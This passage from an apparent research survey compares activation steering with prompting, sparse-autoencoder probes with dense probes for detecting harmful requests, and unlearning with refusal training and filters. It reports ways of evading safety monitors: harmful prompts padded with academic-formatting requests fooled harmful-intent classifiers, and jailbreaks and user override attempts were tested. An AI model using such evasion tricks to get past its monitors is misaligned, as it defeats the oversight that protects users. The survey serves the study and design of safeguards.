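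Wu and colleagues state that they chose the steering strength in AxBench separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen believed AxBench had used one strength for all features, and they present tuning it separately for each feature as a departure. They did use more data to choose the strength, with 20 requests per feature instead of ten.

The comparison with LoRA has a more serious problem, which is that the SAEs were steering towards forum topics, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Nobody reran LoRA on the new topics. They were probably easier, because prompting also scored clearly higher on them, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from the features and kept the topics that fitted them best. A developer who needs a model to stop flattering its users can't choose the target that way, and has to work with whatever features the SAE has for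 flattery.

One of their ablations does support the claim that feature choice matters. Features from their pipeline steered better than random ones when both used the original Neuronpedia labels. Adding the output score made only a modest difference. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting, which suggests that most of the remaining gap is in relevance and fluency. The results may not carry over to other models, since steering Llama 3.1 8B with its SAEs did not work well.

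Choosing features remains an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features and found that adding more top-ranked features didn't steadily improve the result with any of them. Past a certain point, useless or harmful features outweighed the good ones.

### Training better vectors

The method that came last in AxBench scored far higher in a later paper that trained it differently. The method is a supervised steering vector, trained directly to make the example answers more likely. Wu and colleagues fixed its strength at 1 during training, and it scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, report 0.663 for a vector trained on the same objective with varying strengths, and 0.736 when training adjusts the strength along with the vector.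 Prompting scored 0.698 there. AxBench therefore tested this kind of steering in too weak a form to judge it.

How well steering works also depends on which activations are used to build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the texts and token positions that the activations came from. The success rate changed substantially, and it was highest for positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. AxBench's difference-in-means vectors average over all the tokens in the examples, which may be a poor choice.

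Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took prompting as the model to copy. They ran the same answer through a language model with and without a steering instruction in front, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is what the instruction does inside the model. It turned out to be large at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

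*h* ← *h* + α · max(0, *h*·*v* + *b*) · *w*

The method trains *v*, *b* and *w* so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The strongest version on AxBench does this at every layer.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network that takes a description of any concept and moves the activations towards that concept in three small steps. The network needs no examples of a new concept, so they could test it on concepts it wasn't trained on. Bao and colleagues instead simplified the intervention, adding their vector to only four tokens of the user's request.

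| AxBench setting | Prompting | Newer steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.871 (Heyman and Vandeputte) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 1.120 (Heyman and Vandeputte) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, unseen concepts | 0.762 | 1.015 (Jin and colleagues) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, unseen concepts | 1.091 | 1.113 (Jin and colleagues) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.803 (Bao and colleagues) |
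| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.905 (Bao and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32, 100 concepts | 1.060 | 1.102 (Bao and colleagues) |

Steering has beaten the AxBench prompts, convincingly on the small model and narrowly on larger ones. Jin and colleagues report a lead of 0.022 on the 9B model, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their score on the 2B model spans about 0.09.

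These comparisons may now unfairly favor steering. All three papers copied their Gemma prompting scores from earlier work, so the baseline is still a single untuned prompt, while researchers have spent more than a year improving the methods that compete with it. The methods of Heyman and Vandeputte and of Bao and colleagues also learned from 72 written examples of each concept, and the prompt contained none. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding three examples to the prompt on a different benchmark. Prompting's average score rose from 2.90 to 3.35 out of 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 3.10 to 3.12 on Gemma 2 9B, the larger model in AxBench, so the missing examples may not have lowered prompting's AxBench score much on that model.

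The test on unseen concepts avoids this problem, because both methods get only a description of the concept. But the network of Jin and colleagues has 98 million trained parameters on the 2B model and 255 million on the 9B one, and it learned from 16,000 other concepts. On the 2B model, a version trained on 1,900 concepts still did worse than prompting, and one trained on 5,500 did better. Steering was attractive because it needed less training than fine-tuning, and this kind of steering no longer has that advantage.

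### Which behaviours suit steering

Xu and colleagues varied how specific the target was, from showing a broad trait, such as autonomy, to showing that trait by using a set word or phrase, such as "self-authored". On broad personality traits with Gemma 2 9B, difference-in-means scored 3.10 out of 4, the same as prompting with three examples. When the wording was fixed, difference-in-means scored 0.05 and prompting scored 3.47. This probably explains part of the poor AxBench result for difference-in-means, since AxBench took many of its concepts from labels about particular words. The method may therefore work better than that result suggests for safety uses, which mostly concern broad traits like honesty.

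Heyman and Vandeputte tested three such traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They compared the methods at the steering strength where steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, their method scored 83.9 out of 100 for trait expression, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On two Llama models, it was about a point ahead. A plain difference-in-means vector at one layer scored no more than 35 on any of the three models. The successful vectors still depend on prompts, because the researchers trained them on prompted answers, after discarding those in which the prompt failed.

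Prompting has also done well on some tasks unlike those in AxBench. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had models decide which of two round objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. Prompting produced more correct answers than difference-in-means, SAEs and one other activation method. It also brought the models' overall pattern of judgments closer to people's than the other methods did when the models judged kind, but not when they judged size.

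Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, found a task on which prompting is weak. A model had to plan a short, long or safe path across a grid, where a safe path was one that kept away from walls. With worked examples in the prompt, three models found a suitable safe path less than 4% of the time. The paper reports that SAE-based steering, applied to the part of the model that controls which earlier tokens it uses, matched or exceeded prompting across its experiments.

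Steering can also be added to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested how often four models followed formatting instructions. Compliance rose for every model, from a range of 62% to 86% with the instruction in the prompt alone to a range of 83% to 93% with a steering vector added. Coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100 on three models and hardly changed on the fourth. A stricter baseline would have been a prompt improved with the same effort, for example by repeating the instruction or adding examples.

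### Whether prompting is an unfair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions and do nothing comparable for steering. That training is a good explanation of why prompting wins, but papers should still compare steering with prompting, because a developer choosing between the two gets the benefit of the training without extra work.

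The objection is stronger when the aim is to understand the model. A researcher can directly test whether a feature labelled "baseball" really represents baseball by turning it up and watching for baseball in the output. Prompting can't test this, and the right control is a random feature. Jørgensen and Hansen see this kind of test as the main use of SAE steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend for products.

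The best practical argument for steering is that it can hold up better than prompting against users who try to undo the developer's instruction. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write requests that told the model to avoid the concept it was being steered towards. Prompting was the easiest method to override. Vectors added to every token were the most robust but also the most destructive. On a short arithmetic test, Gemma 2 9B answered 93% of questions correctly without steering, 89% with a steering prompt and under 9% with vectors on every token. The four-token version kept accuracy at 67–68% but was less robust. The prompts in this experiment were written for ordinary requests and didn't warn the model that a user might try to countermand them, so a developer who expected such users could probably have done better with prompting too.

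## Giving the baseline less information: dictionary features and linear probes

A developer can monitor a model by training a linear probe on its activations to detect, for example, requests for help with a weapon. From 2024, several groups tried to build better probes from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Some early results were encouraging, but in some of these comparisons the SAE probe used every token of the prompt, while the ordinary probe used only the last token or combined information across tokens in a way that worked poorly for it. In AxBench, SAE features had already performed slightly worse than linear probes at detecting concepts, though counting words was nearly enough to classify the texts it used.

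### Building a probe from dictionary features

An ordinary linear probe, often called a *dense* probe, has thousands of inputs and as many weights. Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes on far fewer inputs, in three steps:

1. They ran each labelled text through the language model, took the activations at the last token and passed them through the SAE's encoder. This gives a long list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero.
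2. For each feature *i*, they computed how much its average differs between the two classes, and kept the *k* features with the largest differences:

   *d*ᵢ = |mean of *z*ᵢ on positive examples − mean of *z*ᵢ on negative examples|

3. They fitted a logistic regression to those *k* features. It computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

   P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)))

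Suppose the task is to find sentences containing the phrase "living room". A feature for rooms averages 4.0 on sentences with the phrase and 0.5 on the others, a difference of 3.5. A feature for commas averages 2.0 and 1.8, a difference of 0.2. The method keeps the room feature and drops the comma feature. Kantamneni and colleagues kept either 16 or 128 features, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features.

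The researchers expected SAE probes to help most when training data are poor. With twenty labelled examples and thousands of weights, a dense probe can separate the classes using many accidental patterns that fail on new text. An SAE probe with 16 inputs is less likely to do this, provided that some of its features represent the concept. The SAE has also learned its features from a huge amount of unlabelled text that isn't used to train the dense probe. But an SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so its features leave out some of the information a dense probe can use. The researchers expected this loss to matter more when clean data are plentiful.

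### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Their baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each.

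With this many methods and tasks, SAE probes were bound to come first somewhere. A researcher who picked out those tasks after seeing the test scores could present them as a success. The test that Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows" prevents this by imitating a developer who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The developer picks whichever method has the highest AUROC on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE probes. The value of the SAE probes is the change in test AUROC:

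gain = (test AUROC of the choice from baselines and SAE probes) − (test AUROC of the choice from baselines alone)

The gain can be negative. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, the developer switches to the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test data and the baseline 0.89, having the extra option has lowered the developer's test score by 0.01.

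With up to 1,024 balanced training examples per task, the developer would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The whole fall comes from those 14 tasks, because the choice didn't change on the other 99. SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison of the best SAE probe with the best baseline, so the selection procedure doesn't explain their poor performance.

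The harder conditions were supposed to favour SAE probes. The researchers cut the training set to as few as 2 examples and, separately, made one class as rare as 5%. Adding SAE probes to the set of available methods brought no meaningful average improvement at any training set size or class balance. This was true even though the selection process favoured SAE probes at the smallest training sizes, where several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe.

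To test noisy data, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels are also wrong in this setting and can't be used to choose a probe, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average. The core results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, except on a few tasks where SAE probes did well.

On eight tasks, the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, and logistic regression usually performed better. One SAE feature detected "living room" in English with an AUROC above 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, though its readable label ("mentions of living rooms") had made it look more general.

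### Letting both probes use the whole prompt

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier one from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. SAE features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts in their "human" dataset. They called the work preliminary and raw activations a strong baseline.

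The Anthropic team's SAE probe relied on *max-pooling*, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so a dangerous phrase in the middle counted as much as one at the end. This suits SAE features because each is zero on most tokens and ideally stands for one concept, so its maximum shows whether that concept came up. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the team also max-pooled the baseline's raw activations, taking the maximum of each number separately. But a model generally stores a concept as a direction that mixes many of these numbers, so the separate maximums gave the baseline little usable information about the prompt.

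Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens, the *attention-pooled* probe. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. For a prompt with activations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, one per token, its score is

score = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*x*ₜ · *v*), where *a*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ · *q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ · *q*)

The vector *v* is an ordinary linear probe that scores every token. The vector *q* determines how much each token counts, through weights *a*ₜ that add up to 1. For example, if a prompt has three tokens and *x*ₜ · *v* is −1, 3 and −1, only the middle token gives evidence of the concept. A last-token probe with the same *v* outputs −1 and misses it. If *x*ₜ · *q* is 0, 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the pooled score is about 2.15.

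They then counted how often an SAE probe beat the baseline under three arrangements:

| Tokens available to the SAE probe | Tokens available to the baseline | Datasets won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Last | 2.2% |
| All | Last | 19.6% |
| All | All | 8.7% |

In the last arrangement, the SAE probe and the baseline each used their last-token version if that did better on validation data. More than half of the apparent wins disappeared once the baseline could use the same tokens. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the best max-pooled SAE probe beat the last-token baseline, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.722, but the attention-pooled probe scored 0.812 without a dictionary.

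These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets for which the paper lists results, although it describes a sample of 60. SAE probes still won on a few datasets in the fairer comparison. When classifying whether medical texts concerned digestive diseases, a max-pooled SAE probe scored 0.686 and the attention-pooled probe 0.655. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues could not rerun Anthropic's original comparison because they had no access to its dataset. Weak pooling therefore remains a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the original advantage.

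The Anthropic study also gave its SAE features information that the baseline lacked. Its best result for SAE features was on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where they scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90. The dictionary in that test was trained on a mix with 90% biology data. The probe on raw activations had no comparable training on biology, so the test can't separate the effect of using a dictionary from the effect of the additional biology text.

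Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, later found a clearer advantage for SAE probes in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o, using a dictionary of about 512,000 features that had no extra training on the subject of the tasks. With enough examples, max-pooled SAE probes detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than last-token dense probes did. Max-pooling the raw activations made dense probes worse, as the argument about mixed directions predicts. They cite the benefits of attention-based probes but did not test one.

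Tillman and Mossing did run a different baseline that also uses information from the earlier tokens. In *prompted probing*, the developer adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains an ordinary probe on the last token of the question. The model has to gather the relevant evidence at that token to answer. Prompted probing worked better than SAE probes when there were few labelled examples and about as well when there were many. It needs extra computation each time the monitor runs, so they still recommend SAE probes where that is impractical. Combining prompts with SAE features added almost nothing, which fits the idea that both mainly supply the same missing information from earlier in the passage.

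In two of four tests with changed data, such as training on English and testing on other languages, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token dense probes that had scored similarly on the original kind of data. For sentiment in film reviews, max-pooling hurt SAE probes when examples were scarce, probably because the last token already held most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

In their critical survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues consider why papers on SAE classifiers disagree. They point out that one set of favourable results on Gemma models used last-token baselines, and that the SAE advantage shrinks against attention-pooled baselines. They don't attribute the whole disagreement to pooling, because the papers also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers.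 To settle it, they call for experiments that give SAE and dense probes the same labels and tuning budget.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and published a large collection of them for other researchers. In a progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) described their attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful requests under new kinds of jailbreak. They chose this task because they thought SAEs might do better there, since a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn superficial quirks of the training data.

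The training set paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The team hid some of the harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The final test used different datasets, different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as putting a dangerous request into capital letters. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words or one style of jailbreak should have failed this test.

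The dense probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this test. Probes on a single SAE feature did worse. With five or more features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of data, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the new kind, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the training text had included no answers from the chat model, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations that included them. This improved the SAE probes, but they still did worse than the dense probe.

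They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which uses all its features at once. Those probes lost only about 0.002 AUROC on familiar data, but 0.039 to 0.048 on the new data. Probe sparsity can't explain this loss, because these probes weren't sparse. The SAE must have dropped information that mattered for generalising.

With the baseline at 0.999, this experiment could show that SAEs do worse or about the same, but not that they do better. The team would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the baseline. In the comments on the update, they said that the size of the gap counted against SAEs.

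The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. Their results on harmful intent were one reason, but the team said these were not enough on their own. They also cited other researchers' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and known faults in SAE features. Their main argument was that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find a useful task on which they beat a good baseline. The team still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

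### Random features as a control

Losing to a dense probe shows that SAE features are not the best inputs for a classifier, but they could still faithfully represent the concepts a model uses. Researchers have supported the claim that they do by testing how well SAEs reconstruct activations, how easily people or language models can describe the features, and how well single features predict concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how an SAE would score on such tests if part of it were random.

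A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. The researchers trained versions with the decoder's directions fixed at random values, with the encoder's weights fixed at random values, or with directions that could move only slightly from a random start. They report that these controls nearly match normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as changing which country Paris is in without changing the language spoken there.

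Most of these close matches come from the mildest control, in which training could still adjust the directions. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. The stricter controls, which fixed either the directions or the encoder at random values, did noticeably worse on some tests. Their editing score was roughly 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal SAE, and they explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%.

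The random encoder is the control that matters for probing, because a probe uses only the encoder's output. In one comparison, the normal SAE had an accuracy of 0.70 and the random-encoder version 0.65, with guessing at 0.50, so random features gave about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Among 73,728 features, one is likely to correlate partly with almost any concept. That correlation can hold on new data, but it doesn't show that training discovered the concept. An SAE paper that reports single-feature accuracy without this control therefore credits training with accuracy that the same number of random features would have achieved.

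Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up known features, to check which ones an SAE found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

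Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found another way the standard scores mislead. In many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance in the activations along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score however poorly it reproduces the rest. Their SAEs for one Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart when they trained the SAE again from a different random start.

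This fault can be fixed: when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Better SAEs might make better probes, but this fix probably wouldn't reverse the results above, because Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team both worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. That model had the weakest dominant direction of the ten tested, and about 90% of its top features recurred even without the fix.

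### What SAEs may still be good for

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of DeepMind's update that probing was a poor test of SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. "Harmful intent" could be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case a probe restricted to a few features would do worse than a dense one, however accurate those features were. Smith and colleagues accepted that they couldn't distinguish this from the SAE failing to learn a concept that the model has.

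Artificial data can separate the two explanations because the true features are known. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression reached 0.974. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Every target was a real feature that a linear probe could find, so the shortfall comes from the SAE. As a contest between the two methods, the comparison would be unfair to the SAE, which trained without labels, while the logistic regression learned from labels on more than a million examples. The comparison also covered only the 4,096 most common features.

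The choice of layer may also have favoured dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept might be concentrated in a few SAE features at another layer but spread over many weak clues at layer 20. A dense probe can combine those clues, but an SAE probe limited to 16 features can't. Choosing each method's layer on validation data would remove this doubt. A smaller bias favoured SAE probes, since the researchers used test scores to choose which SAEs and how many features to use.

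The strongest practical case for SAEs is that people can read the features. All three teams that inspected their SAE probes' features found faults in their datasets. At DeepMind, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the dense probe, so the published result understates the SAE's contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. Another feature led them to sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which a well-known grammar dataset wrongly labels as correct.

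In Bricken and colleagues' synthetic data, a feature for academic formatting instructions had become associated with harmless prompts. They exploited this by adding requests for an abstract or a 2,000-word limit to 300 harmful prompts, and both the SAE classifier and the dense classifier then rated nearly all of them harmless. As a baseline, they looked for suspicious phrases using the individual activation numbers with the largest weights. They found phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either classifier.

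That baseline, like max-pooled activations, was weak because single numbers mean little by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one, running a complete dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it responded most. For the probe trained on human and AI writing, those places were mostly punctuation, which points to the same fault found with the SAE. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset.

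In both cases the researchers already knew from the SAE what they were looking for. A fairer test would give two teams the same faulty dataset, one with an SAE and the other with a dense probe, and compare how long each takes to find the fault. The team with the dense probe would probably have the most trouble with a secondary fault, because the probe produces one score that mixes everything it has learned, while an SAE probe lists its features separately. For a developer who already knows what to detect and has labels, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. They see a better case for an SAE when the same features can be used for many questions or help to discover something unexpected.

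Marks puts more weight on removing a known bias when nobody has labels for it. A classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies may rely on gender. With an SAE, a person can read the feature descriptions and switch off the ones about gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks and colleagues had shown this working, but deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed and that the result was weaker evidence for the method, but maintained that few other techniques could work at all where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise often, because a developer willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect the missing labels instead.

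## Comparing only with similar methods: unlearning, refusal training and filters

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but does not remove the underlying knowledge, so a user who gets around the refusal can still obtain it. Researchers developed unlearning to remove that knowledge. A developer choosing a safeguard needs to know whether unlearning works better than refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. Most papers on new unlearning methods compared them only with other unlearning methods, so their results could not show this.

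### How the algorithms work

An unlearning algorithm needs a trained model and two collections of text. The *forget set* holds what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The *retain set* holds what it should keep, such as general biology. The ideal result would match a model trained from the start without the forget set, but retraining a large model takes too much compute, so researchers train the existing model briefly instead. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) collects nine such algorithms in one code library, including the four described here.

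Each algorithm minimises a loss *L*. The model being trained assigns probability *p*(*x*) to a text *x*, and the original model assigns it probability *p*₀(*x*). E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

*Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability of the forget set:

*L* = E_F[log *p*(*x*)]

A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until the model writes nonsense on every subject. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight α:

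*L* = E_F[log *p*(*x*)] − α E_R[log *p*(*x*)]

This protects other knowledge, but the first term still has no limit. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) replaces it with one that cannot fall below zero:

*L* = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + *r*^β)], where *r* = *p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)

At the start of training, *r* is 1 and NPO pushes each text's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. NPO multiplies this push by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), which shrinks as *r* falls. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 0.013 once a passage's log-probability has fallen by 50, so training has little further effect on that passage. Researchers often add the retain term from gradient difference to NPO as well.

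*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes activations instead of output probabilities:

*L* = E_F‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + E_R‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activation there, *u* is a fixed random vector and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless value, and the second keeps all other activations at their original values.

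### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test researchers most often use to judge it. The test uses multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers, so the questions cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. To check that a model has kept its other abilities, researchers usually run MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

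Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, are less confident about low scores, warning that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it retains. They consider simple metrics useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for real safety decisions.

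The first published comparisons with RMU on WMDP were with other unlearning methods, and this practice has continued. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method against gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and several variants, but not against refusal training or a filter.

### Prompts and filters as baselines

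Thaker and colleagues tested prompts and filters on three unlearning benchmarks. They concluded that these guardrails can perform comparably to fine-tuning, but the results vary a lot between the benchmarks.

In the first benchmark, a model has to forget the Harry Potter books. A short prompt telling Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved the model's familiarity with them, as rated by GPT-4, but 20 steps of unlearning reduced it further. The prompt also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of unlearning lowered it only to 56%.

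The second benchmark, TOFU, uses facts about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the facts and then try to make it forget some of the authors. A prompt had no effect, but a keyword filter that withheld any answer naming one of those authors blocked 92–100% of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others. The unlearning methods tested in the original TOFU paper struggled to make the model forget some facts while retaining other knowledge.

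On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues used a filter that checked with Llama 2 7B whether each question would suit a general college exam. If not, the filter instructed the model to give a random incorrect answer. The table below also includes a trained classifier. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. All figures are percentage accuracies, where lower is better on the three WMDP subjects and higher is better on MMLU. SSD is an older unlearning method.

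| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Trained classifier | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 55.7 |

The filter roughly matched SSD on forgetting and lowered the MMLU score far less. It did not match RMU on biology or cybersecurity. It beat RMU by 10 points on chemistry, but the RMU model's chemistry score is identical to the original model's, so presumably nobody had trained it to forget chemistry.

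The classifier came close to RMU on biology, but it had better training data. Thaker and colleagues trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, while RMU used scientific papers. A classifier trained on those papers did no better than chance on the questions.

Another filter, ECO, appeared to do better still. It uses a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and corrupts them before the model processes them. Thaker and colleagues found that the WMDP classifier in the first version of the ECO paper had learned a quirk of the evaluation software, which puts a phrase naming the topic before each question. The word "college" appeared in the topics of the harmless questions but not the hazardous ones. Without the phrase, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

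### Good filters or blind metrics

Filtering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so if a filtered model gets the same score as an unlearned one, the score cannot be measuring what remains in the weights. This is the best-supported conclusion from the guardrail results, and it holds even if the filters would fail in practice.

WMDP accuracy is also misleading when the baseline is a model instructed to answer incorrectly. If that model knew every answer and followed the instruction perfectly, it would score 0%, which would look better than the roughly 25% that a model that had forgotten everything would get by guessing.

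The results are weaker evidence about whether filters are good safeguards, because Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask ordinary questions. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that developers keep behind an interface, so it is fair to compare RMU with a filter. But they also considered users who try to jailbreak the model, and a filter would have to be tested against those users too. The TOFU keyword search is too weak for that, because it misses any answer that describes a forgotten author without giving the name.

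RMU may itself work more like a filter than its scores suggest. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that RMU trains a model to forget. The correct option remained, and the original model generally scored slightly higher than before. The RMU model's score fell 28 points, to near chance. A model that had lost only some facts about dangerous viruses should still have answered these questions easily. RMU seems to react to the vocabulary, which the standard test doesn't detect because it keeps hazardous and harmless material in separate questions.

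Many other results have the same weakness. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate questions. On TOFU, they put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. A model trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors tended to refuse both. ECO refused both or answered both. Combining the questions hardly affected gradient ascent, which had the lowest retention score on single questions.

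Better metrics can detect more of what the model still knows. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 without them, then measured how well each of twelve metrics separated the two groups. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. But some metrics that separated the groups well changed a lot when the researchers stored an unlearned model's weights at lower precision, even though lowering precision cannot add knowledge. The most reliable metric overall was *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word.

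### Refusal training as a baseline

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared RMU and NPO with refusal training on one model, Zephyr 7B, a comparison that most papers lacked. The refusal training used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was correct. NPO is essentially DPO without the preferred answer, so refusal training was a very close alternative to a method that researchers already used for unlearning.

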